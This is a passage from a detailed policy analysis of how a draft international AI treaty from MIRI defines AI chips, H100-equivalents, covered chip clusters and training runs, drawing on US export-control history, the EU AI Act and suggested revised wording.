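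Scher and colleagues base their H100-equivalent on the same measure. They define one H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100 SXM, "989 TFLOP/s in FP16" (989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits), or a TPP of 15,824. The two figures agree for the H100 but not for every chip. A B300 equals 2.5 H100s by 16-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP, and the draft does not specify which figure applies. Its owner would choose 2.5. The higher figure is relevant in practice because NVIDIA has published a method for training models largely in 4-bit numbers.

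A smaller problem comes from rounding. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without it, which gives a TPP of 15,832 for one chip and 253,312 for 16. The draft requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, which it sets at 253,184, so 16 actual H100s would be slightly over a limit meant to allow them. *Article II*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, rounds up to 990 trillion and sets the limit at 253,440, so the same 16 chips would be under it. The parties could avoid this problem by setting one H100-equivalent at a TPP of 16,000 and treating the name as a label.

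### US chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists advanced AI chips in an entry called 3A090. The table shows how the entry's tests changed and what NVIDIA and its competitor AMD had available to sell under each version.

| Date | Test | Chips that fell outside it or qualified | Time until the next change |
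|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed if TPP is at least 4,800 and chip-to-chip bandwidth at least 600 GB/s | A800 and H800: 400 GB/s | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Licence needed if TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92; lower band for weaker data-centre chips | H20: TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | 18 months |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 and chips that match its memory or chip-to-chip bandwidth | RTX Pro 6000D: about 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 3 months, when the government agreed to license the H20 |
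| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200: 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s; AMD's MI325X: 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s | No change to these limits reported by November 2026 |

The 2022 limits closely matched NVIDIA's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a chip-to-chip bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so NVIDIA could avoid the requirement by reducing only one. The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS had expected slow links to make chips much less useful in large clusters, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By common estimates, the run used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times the limit in the MIRI draft. DeepSeek-R1 is built on V3.

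In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test, so a high TPP alone was enough to require a licence. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS added performance density to stop buyers from "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If a maker cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit, but would still need a licence because its density would remain 19.4. A second band covered weaker data-centre chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. For some of these chips, exporters could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls such chips a "gray zone".

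The H20 stayed just below both thresholds of the second band, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. NVIDIA achieved this by disabling much of the processing capacity on a full-size H100 chip. The density calculation still counts the inactive area, so a maker can lower the figure by leaving silicon unused. NVIDIA also gave the H20 better memory than the H100, because the rule did not limit memory.

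Until December 2024, BIS's hardware controls concentrated on processors, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. A new rule that month added high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate component. Sales of NVIDIA's H20 continued until April 2025, when the government told the company that the chip needed a licence. According to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors, the requirement also applied to any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. It then developed the RTX Pro 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory. Writing to one company let BIS restrict the H20 quickly, but other manufacturers had no published rule to follow.

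#### The rules for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) left the 3A090 limits in place but changed how officials judge licence applications. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence for China. They now consider each case if the chip stays below both of the new limits. Of the two chips the rule names, AMD's MI325X is only 200 points under the TPP limit and the H200 is more than 5,000 under, according to calculations in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

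The rule contains three ideas that a treaty could borrow. The first is its definition of memory bandwidth, which includes all traffic between the processor and its main memory that is not already counted as interconnect bandwidth. This prevents a maker from leaving traffic uncounted by describing its memory as being on an external connection.

The second is testing by an independent American laboratory, which has to confirm each shipment's specifications from a sample it chooses. The laboratory must have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. Under a treaty, the parties would have to replace the requirement that the laboratory be American with an arrangement that China also trusted.

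The US rule on chip exports to China makes it less attractive to design a chip that falls just under its limit. According to the rule's summary, it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. The amended regulations don't include this cut-off date, but they limit the total computing power of any chip exported to China to half of what American customers have received from the same chip. A version made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

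It is too early to know how well this works. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H100 and H200 generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and that Beijing also restricts imports. Neither company has had much commercial reason to design a new chip for the January limits.

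#### The rule now in force

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) and mainly concerns data centres that rent out computing power. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists no change to the limits for individual chips, and Financial Express still described the January policy as the one for the H200.

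The part about factories matters more for the definition of a chip. A factory may not know how fast a customer's chip will be once another company has packaged it with memory. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore presumed that certain processors from advanced production lines are restricted data-centre chips. A manufacturer could rebut this presumption by, for example, showing that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November rule narrows these options for designers in China and many other countries, and gives more weight to whether BIS has approved the designer. Holland & Knight point out that even an Israeli company can't become an "authorized" designer, and will face immediate disruption unless it already has "approved" status.

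A presumption based on transistor count could work in a treaty, because factory inspectors can check the count early and the presumption applies to everyone alike. Approval by nationality would be unworkable, at least between parties that are supposed to have equal obligations.

### Earlier limits on supercomputers

The US government had earlier faced similar difficulties with whole computers. Its limit for supercomputers, which it had to keep raising after 1991, was based on composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, adopted the same measure. The measure gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, counting a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit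 operation as half.

In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the US government had classified its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. In January 2002 President George W. Bush announced another increase in the export-control threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

In 2006 a BIS rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), replaced the measure with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. It expresses them in trillions per second and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75, which the Wassenaar states have since had to raise to 70.

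Higher limits kept ordinary computers out of the controls, but they could not make the measure suitable for AI chips. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI developers moved to 16 bits and then to 8 and 4. NVIDIA designed its chips accordingly. An H100 can do about 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second, but a B300 can do little more than one trillion. Adjusted Peak Performance therefore rates the B300 far below the H100, although the B300's Total Processing Performance (TPP) is nearly four times as high. No change to the limit would correct this, because the formula doesn't count the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The experts who maintain a treaty's chip definition need the power to replace the measure as well as change the limit.

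### "AI chip" in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define an AI chip in words and use TPP only to add chips together. Their definition has four parts, which give conflicting answers for a gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090:

- AI chips are circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". A gaming card is not, so it falls outside.
- The term "includes GPUs, TPUs, NPUs, and other AI accelerators". A gaming card is built around a GPU, so it falls inside.
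- The term "may" include other hardware that someone can effectively repurpose. A gaming card might therefore be included even if the first sentence excludes it.
- AI chips are a subset of "advanced computer chips", which come from a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. The RTX 5090 passes this test easily.

A government that owned a warehouse of these cards would cite the first sentence in a dispute with an inspector, who would cite the second. Phones raise a similar problem. Many contain a neural processing unit (NPU), but it is one section of a larger processor that mostly does other things, so it is unclear whether the whole processor counts as an AI chip.

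#### The 28-nanometre limit

The 28-nanometre limit is a generous outer boundary. Manufacturers began mass production at 28 nanometres around 2011, and the limit includes every current AI accelerator as well as chips in phones, cars and televisions. It also includes Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, from 2015, which was made at 28 nanometres and performed 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 736, less than a twentieth of an H100's.

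But because AI chips must be a subset of these advanced chips, a processor from a 40-nanometre factory can't count as an AI chip, however fast it is. This gap is probably small today, because a state would need far more silicon and electricity to match a modern cluster with such processors. It still conflicts with the purpose of the sentence about repurposed hardware. The process-node limit also assumes that every relevant device has a process node, which may not be true of an optical processor. The limit would do less harm as guidance on which factories to inspect first.

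#### The missing annex

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the annex that would define AI chips more precisely does not exist yet, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study. An annex could settle the status of the RTX 5090, but only if the agreement gave the annex precedence over the examples in Article II. Otherwise, a party could still rely on the words "This includes GPUs".

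In the notes to Article II, Scher and colleagues write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on a cluster's total computing capacity. This is sensible for clusters, since 16 H100-equivalents are the same amount of computing whatever the chips are called.

But the term "AI chip" also matters in provisions that don't involve clusters. Article I allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities that could potentially lead to" superintelligence without supervision. If the clause beginning "that could potentially lead to" qualifies only the manufacturing capabilities, a student in a non-party state is forbidden to own even one gaming card that counts as an AI chip. The definition of chip-making equipment also depends on the term, because it covers equipment used to make, test or package AI chips. If gaming processors are AI chips,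 the equipment on every line that packages them is AI chip manufacturing equipment, and its sale is restricted.

The notes on chip production on the book's website make the stronger claim that AI chips are "easily differentiated" from products such as phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (If Anyone Builds It). The two notes can both be right. The website's test describes only current designs, and an inspector at a packaging plant today could easily tell an H100 from a phone processor. Other chips are harder to classify. Gaming cards have the matrix circuits but use ordinary graphics memory. The American company Cerebras makes one of the largest AI chips on the market, a processor the size of a dinner plate that keeps its working data in memory on the processor itself. It has no high-bandwidth memory, so an inspector who looked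 for that would miss it.

### Gaming cards and general supercomputers

An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, or 0.42 H100-equivalents, and 32 GB of memory. It costs far less than an H100. Nobody could train a frontier model on one card, but 38 cards together exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

The US rules try to separate gaming from AI by asking whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. Chips that are not can escape the restrictions if their TPP is below 4,800. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes an exception for those above that level, which requires exporters to China to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer. NVIDIA preferred to avoid this procedure for its RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023, two months after the rule was published, it introduced a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with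 a TPP of about 4,700. Meanwhile, the trade press reported that Chinese workshops were rebuilding 4090s, which NVIDIA had marketed for gaming, with coolers suited to AI servers.

A treaty can treat gaming cards more simply than an export rule can, because it doesn't have to decide whether each sale is acceptable. It can count the cards as AI chips without placing duties on individual owners. Scher and colleagues chose their cluster limit partly so that ordinary people would not break it by accident. The burden falls on whoever has to track the cards. Makers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year, many through small shops. An inspectorate could not follow each one, but it could ask makers and wholesalers to report large orders.

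General supercomputers are the opposite case, with few machines and powerful owners. Japan's Fugaku, used for weather and drug research, has 158,976 processors and no GPUs. Each processor has a TPP of only about 216, far below any limit the United States has set for a single chip. Together they can perform 2.15 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second, as many as about 2,200 H100s. A definition based only on the performance of individual chips would therefore exclude Fugaku.

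Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of clusters that need monitoring. This would include El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the US government uses to simulate its nuclear weapons. It has more than 44,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. The machine could clearly train a large model, so exempting it would leave a serious gap in an agreement. However, the United States would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near it, and China would be just as reluctant to open its own weapons laboratories. The solution is probably a special inspection procedure for such sites, because defining their processors as something other than AI chips would give every party a reason to move its training there.

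### A possible annex entry

These cases suggest how to write the annex that the combined definition of an AI chip refers to. For example:

> The performance of a device is its Total Processing Performance, taken in the number format that gives the highest result. All processors in one package count together, and operations skipped through sparsity do not count. The peak rate is the highest that the maker has claimed or the Technical Body has measured. A device exceeds the level in this Annex if its performance is 1,600 or more, or if the bandwidth between its processors and their separate memory chips is 2,000 GB/s or more. One H100-equivalent is a performance of 16,000.

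The third paragraph deliberately uses "or" because the 2022 American rule joined its two tests with "and", which let NVIDIA avoid the rule by reducing only one of the measured values. The H20 would exceed both limits in this definition. The memory test counts only data exchanged with separate memory chips, because even ordinary processors exchange data with their small internal memories at very high rates. The Cerebras processor would therefore fall outside the memory test, but the speed test would still cover it.

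The figure of 1,600 is the lowest TPP in the American limits since 2023, about a tenth of an H100's TPP. It would include mid-range gaming cards such as the RTX 5070, which has a TPP of almost 2,000 and launched at $549. A limit of 4,800 would exclude most gaming cards, but manufacturers could design new chips to stay just below it, and just four of those would exceed the computing power of an H100. The lower limit is safer as long as exceeding it means only that a chip counts towards a cluster. If the parties also wanted to register every AI chip individually, they would need a second, higher limit for registration.

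## Defining the cluster

Under the MIRI draft, a person in a member state may keep an H100 in a cupboard. Inspectors take an interest only when the equivalent of more than 16 of them are together. An agreement of this kind therefore needs a definition of the chip and a second one that determines when separate chips count as one set. Drafters can choose from four tests:

- **Same site.** An inspector can apply this test by counting. The text has to say whether a site is a room, a building or a campus, and two tenants of one data centre may have nothing to do with each other.
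- **Network speed.** A fast link shows that chips could train one model together. Any figure dates quickly because ordinary connections keep getting faster.
- **Common ownership.** This works for companies that publish accounts, but many AI developers rent their chips, and a group can own hardware through dozens of subsidiaries.
- **Common task.** This comes closest to the agreement's purpose and can cover chips in different countries. But an inspector has to find out what the chips are computing, which is much harder than counting them.

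### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues use three of these tests and leave out ownership. Their "covered chip cluster" is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between the separate machines that hold them adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
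- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. It would also submit a register of the chips, with their serial numbers and network connections, and update it every 90 days.

Meeting one condition is enough, so 20 H100s still boxed in a warehouse are a covered cluster. This is sensible, since the owner could have them running within days. The third condition sets no minimum connection speed, so it includes chips on different continents that work on the same job over slow connections.

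The wording has three weaknesses. The first is the phrase "any set of AI chips or". A set can be any collection, such as every gaming card in Belgium, and on that reading the three conditions have no effect. Deleting the phrase would solve this.

Defining a cluster by co-location without an ownership test also produces odd results. If gaming cards count as AI chips, 38 tenants of one tower block who each own an RTX 5090 would together have a covered cluster, even if they don't know each other.

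The bandwidth test has a similar flaw because it uses a sum. Twenty-six homes with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections add up to 26 Gbit/s, which is above the 25 Gbit/s limit. Scher and colleagues evidently didn't intend this, because they chose 25 Gbit/s as a speed that internet connections outside data centres don't reach. But the Swiss provider Init7 has sold 25 Gbit/s connections to households since 2021, so some homes are now exactly at the limit.

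### Why the limit is 16

The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s compute with 8-bit numbers and achieve 50% of their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The chips would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. They conclude that reaching the lower threshold with undeclared chips would be feasible, but reaching the higher one would be somewhat impractical.

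These times depend on the number format. The draft measures a cluster by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), so a cluster at the limit can do more operations per second on shorter numbers if its chips support them:

seconds to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 × bit length ÷ (0.5 × 253,440 × 10^12)

The result is four years at 16 bits, two years at 8 bits and one year at 4 bits. If developers learn to train whole models at 4 bits, the margin will therefore shrink from two years to one on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic, such as the B300.

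The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to prevent people from substantially improving existing models. Under the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s would reach that figure in 73 days. The cluster limit is therefore much less effective at enforcing this ban than the ban on large new models.

Scher and colleagues also chose this number because they think the training possible on 16 H100s poses little risk as long as the agreement also bans research into better algorithms. They wanted to leave hobbyists alone too, and note that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. Gaming cards can exceed the limit for much less. At the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, the 38 cards needed cost about $76,000.

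### The cluster in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of 2023 contained a much narrower definition. The text in the Federal Register (2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, a cluster had to meet all of the following:

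- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Its theoretical maximum was 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The last figure equals about 101,000 H100s if one counts 16-bit operations, which is over 6,000 times the MIRI limit. The thresholds differ so much because the order was meant to collect information from companies about the very largest facilities, while the MIRI draft is meant to leave no useful cluster unsupervised.

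The order did not specify a number format. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which lowers the number of chips needed to reach the threshold to about 50,500. Counting sparsity, as NVIDIA's advertised speeds do, halves that to about 25,300. A company with 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued that its cluster was above or below the threshold.

BIS, the export-control bureau, proposed a revised definition in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (September 2024). The proposal excluded sparsity and counted one multiply-accumulate step as two operations, but still did not specify the bit length. It also dropped the requirement of a single data centre, so two linked buildings with 60,000 H100s each could have counted as one cluster. However, it narrowed the definition by raising the network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s.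 BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The memory limit of 2026

The MIRI draft of November 2025 measured clusters by speed alone. Five months later, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) called this too narrow. The new wording also covers clusters whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The paper makes this change because it concludes, from published experiments and a simulation, that training spread over many small sites is more feasible than the drafters had assumed.

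The old definition already covered such a network, because its chips would be performing a workload together. But MIRI points out that a prohibition is not necessarily enforceable. An inspector who found one small site would have had to show that it was part of a larger network. A memory limit removes the need for that proof, because any site above the limit is a covered cluster, whatever its chips are doing.

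MIRI estimates that, with the change, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many separate groups of chips. The estimates come from a summary of a research report that MIRI had not yet published, and they extrapolate from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has built. MIRI also writes that the change "closes" the loophole, but its figures don't support a claim that strong, since a determined government could pay the higher cost. In the same post, MIRI relies on other measures to expose such a project, including whistleblowers, challenge inspections and an early count of existing chips.

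#### Training across many sites

Any definition of a cluster based on a single location or fast links can miss training distributed across distant sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research showing that distributed training weakens the assumption that frontier training happens in one large, power-hungry location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a finding that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it was unclear whether such methods could keep up with the frontier.

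One model of that size, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 from 2024, was trained on about a trillion word fragments. Its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment. That is six times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold but 6% of the level at which the draft would ban training.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit for unmonitored clusters might be a sufficient response. If it were not, the parties could lower the permitted size, but this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Some sceptics reject the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That would be true of an agreement that tried to cover every processor, but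 the objection is weaker against one that covers chips from a few factories. It grows stronger as developers learn to train on more ordinary hardware and slower connections.

A definition can also forbid splitting a cluster to avoid the limits. Banks in the United States must report large cash transactions, and it is an offence to break up a payment to avoid the report. Article V of the MIRI draft similarly forbids parties to split up chips so that a set no longer counts as a covered cluster. This rule depends on proving intent, so it supplements the numerical limits rather than replacing them.

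### Applying both limits

The table applies MIRI's April 2026 wording to five sets of hardware, each in one building. It uses the makers' published specifications, except for the H20, whose figures come from the trade press. The limits are 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,440) and 1,280 GB of memory.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Covered by speed? | Covered by memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
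| Two servers with eight H100s each | 15.99 | 1,280 | No | No |
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 24 | 1,920 | Yes | Yes |
| GB200 NVL72, an NVIDIA rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 182 | about 13,400 | Yes | Yes |
| 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips | 29.7 | 1,024 | Yes | No |
| A rack with 32 H20s | 4.8 | 3,072 | No | Yes |

Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep 107 H20 chips in one building without declaring them. Adding the memory limit reduces that to 13. For the H200, which has more memory, the number falls from 16 to 9. The draft still needs the speed limit, as the TPU example shows.

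The two H100 servers fall just outside the definition, and one gaming card elsewhere in the building would push them over both limits. Eight-chip servers are a standard product, so many laboratories will own exactly two. A limit of 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 GB would allow for a gaming card and still cover three servers.

The unit of memory is also ambiguous. Memory makers use "gigabyte" for 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than the billion bytes of the international standard. Two H100 servers have 1,280 GB by the makers' convention and about 1,374 GB by the standard one, and the higher figure would make them a covered cluster.

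MIRI's definition uses the term "accelerator memory" without saying what it includes, although the accompanying explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which is narrower. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a graphics processor that has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory with a CPU that has 480 GB of other memory, which the graphics processor can also use. Three GH200s therefore have 288 GB of accelerator memory if only the high-bandwidth memory counts, or 1,728 GB if the CPU's memory counts too.

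The new sentence also awkwardly describes memory as "greater than 16 H100-equivalents", although the draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of speed. The figure of 1,280 GB makes the meaning clear enough, but the parties should state the memory limit only in gigabytes.

### The mismatch with Article V

Article II defines covered chip clusters, and Article V, which contains the duty to declare them, restates the definition in different wording. Paragraph 1 of Article V applies to covered chip clusters "as defined in Article II", with a bracketed note that these are sets with "capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". The note does not mention memory. Paragraph 2 allows chips outside covered clusters to stay in undeclared buildings, with a bracketed note that these are chips with "capacity less than 16 H100-equivalents".

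A lawyer for the owner of the H20 rack would start with paragraph 2. The rack's chips have a capacity of 4.8 H100-equivalents, and the treaty expressly permits chips below 16 to remain where they are. The lawyer would argue that, because "i.e." means "that is", the parties chose to attach the duties in Article V to speed alone, whatever the term means elsewhere.

A lawyer for the inspectors would reply that paragraph 1 refers to Article II by name, and that a summary in brackets can't remove half of a definition. He could add that her reading would give the memory limit almost no effect, because Article V contains the main duties that depend on it. His argument is better, but a dispute could last for months, and the rack might stay uninspected in the meantime.

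The brackets also omit a set of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is neither above nor below 16 and so falls under neither the duty nor the permission. Deleting both brackets would remove this gap and the conflict over memory. It is safer not to paraphrase a defined term, because anyone who changes the term has to check every article that paraphrases it.

### Objections to the number

Some critics think a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at half their peak 16-bit speed. Since models trained with that much compute have not yet caused a catastrophe, an agreement could allow 64 H100s. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, a developer with 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match today's frontier.

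The drafters reply that their limit has to fit a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower. On their assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 in six months. The disagreement is therefore about the training threshold, because a threshold of 10^24 justifies a much smaller cluster limit than one of 10^27 would.

The limit will also affect more people as hardware improves. A single server with eight B300s is equivalent to about 30 H100s, so a hospital or university department that buys one would have to put it under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues reply that small owners could move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. That will satisfy many businesses, but it is harder for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records off its premises.

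Other critics doubt that anyone could verify so low a limit, because undeclared sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to find. The number of declared sites would also be a burden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. The MIRI limit is less than a fifth of that capacity.

Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find and call their own limit "likely to be challenging". For small sites they rely on domestic authorities, which can require owners to report, examine sales records and interview technicians under international oversight. They also expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters. This depends on each government wanting to find the chips on its own territory,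 and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could undermine its own search. They propose intelligence gathering and challenge inspections as further safeguards.

They also describe a staged alternative in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would match the inspectors' growing capacity but give states more time to hide chips. As a precedent for accepting such limits, they mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

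The limit could be raised because verification is difficult, or lowered because training can be spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues lean towards lowering it and mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision. That would fit their aim of stopping progress, but it would cover every H100 server with even one extra card.

### Possible wording

A definition that avoids the drafting problems above could read:

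> "Covered chip cluster" means AI chips that together exceed 18 H100-equivalents or 1,440 gigabytes of accelerator memory and that meet at least one of these conditions: (a) they are on one site, whether or not they are connected or in use; (b) the machines that hold them can each exchange data with the others at more than 25 Gbit/s, directly or through other machines; (c) they perform parts of the same computation, wherever they are and whoever owns them. Chips in separate private homes do not count together under (a). A gigabyte is 2^30 bytes. Accelerator memory is all memory that an AI chip can use directly, including memory it shares with another processor.

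The bandwidth test now applies to each machine, so a street of ordinary internet connections no longer counts as a cluster. The exception for private homes protects the tenants of the tower block from the first condition only, so condition (c) would still apply if they combined their cards to train one model.

The definition of a site would need its own annex, because a campus can have a dozen buildings and several owners. Volunteers already lend their computers to scientific projects that split one calculation among thousands of homes, and under condition (c) a project that used enough gaming cards would become a covered cluster. The parties could exempt computations that do not train or run AI models, but inspectors would then have to verify what the volunteers' machines were doing.

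## Defining the training run

The limits on chips and clusters exist mainly to enforce a limit on training. Whether a project breaks the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP depends on four drafting decisions: which computation counts, when a run begins and ends, how to count operations, and whether to add up successive runs on one model.

### Which computation counts

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text or images. Post-training may then include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. Developers also use the same chips for other work, such as running small experiments, generating training data, testing models and answering customers' questions.

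Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model learns by competing against itself) and large hyperparameter searches, which test many training settings. Pre-training is the run that first optimises the parameters, and post-training is any later run. Training a model that existed before the agreement always counts as post-training.

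Whether a computation changes the parameters matters less under the EU's AI Act. Its recital 111 includes compute used for activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule of counting all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

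The Commission applies this broad count only to the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. It has a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold it counts only the operations that contribute directly to parameter updates, so one model can have two different training totals under the same law.

### When a run begins and ends

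Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released openly in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. It reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, mostly from faulty hardware. If a run ended whenever the computation stopped, those 54 days would count as hundreds of runs. At 40% of the chips' top speed, each would have used about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP on average, far below the threshold of the MIRI ban.

Scher and colleagues don't say when a run ends. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, even after the model goes on sale. Smaller experimental runs may come before that start. The Commission's approach solves the problem of interruptions, but it fits awkwardly with the rule on synthetic data, which a developer may generate before pre-training starts.

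The start of a training run matters because the MIRI draft requires states to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, with the code, the data and an estimate of its size. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is more lenient. It treats a run as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time.

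Both versions assume that the developer knows the size of the run in advance. This is usually true of pre-training, which takes months of planning, but less often of reinforcement learning, which a developer may continue for as long as the model keeps improving. A developer could plan a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, see good results and continue past 10^22 without having reported anything.

The EU requires developers to estimate total compute before the large run, keep track of it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Two weeks is too long for a treaty that prohibits training, because Meta's cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in 26 minutes and 10^24 in less than two days. A treaty could instead require developers to stop at the lower threshold until they have approval.

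### How to count the operations

#### From the model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

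training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and nearly four times the EU threshold for systemic risk. But it is less than 40% of the 10^26 operations that American laws use as a threshold, so the draft treaty would ban training the model, while California's law would not cover it.

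A treaty that included the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens would have to specify active parameters, because many recent models use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

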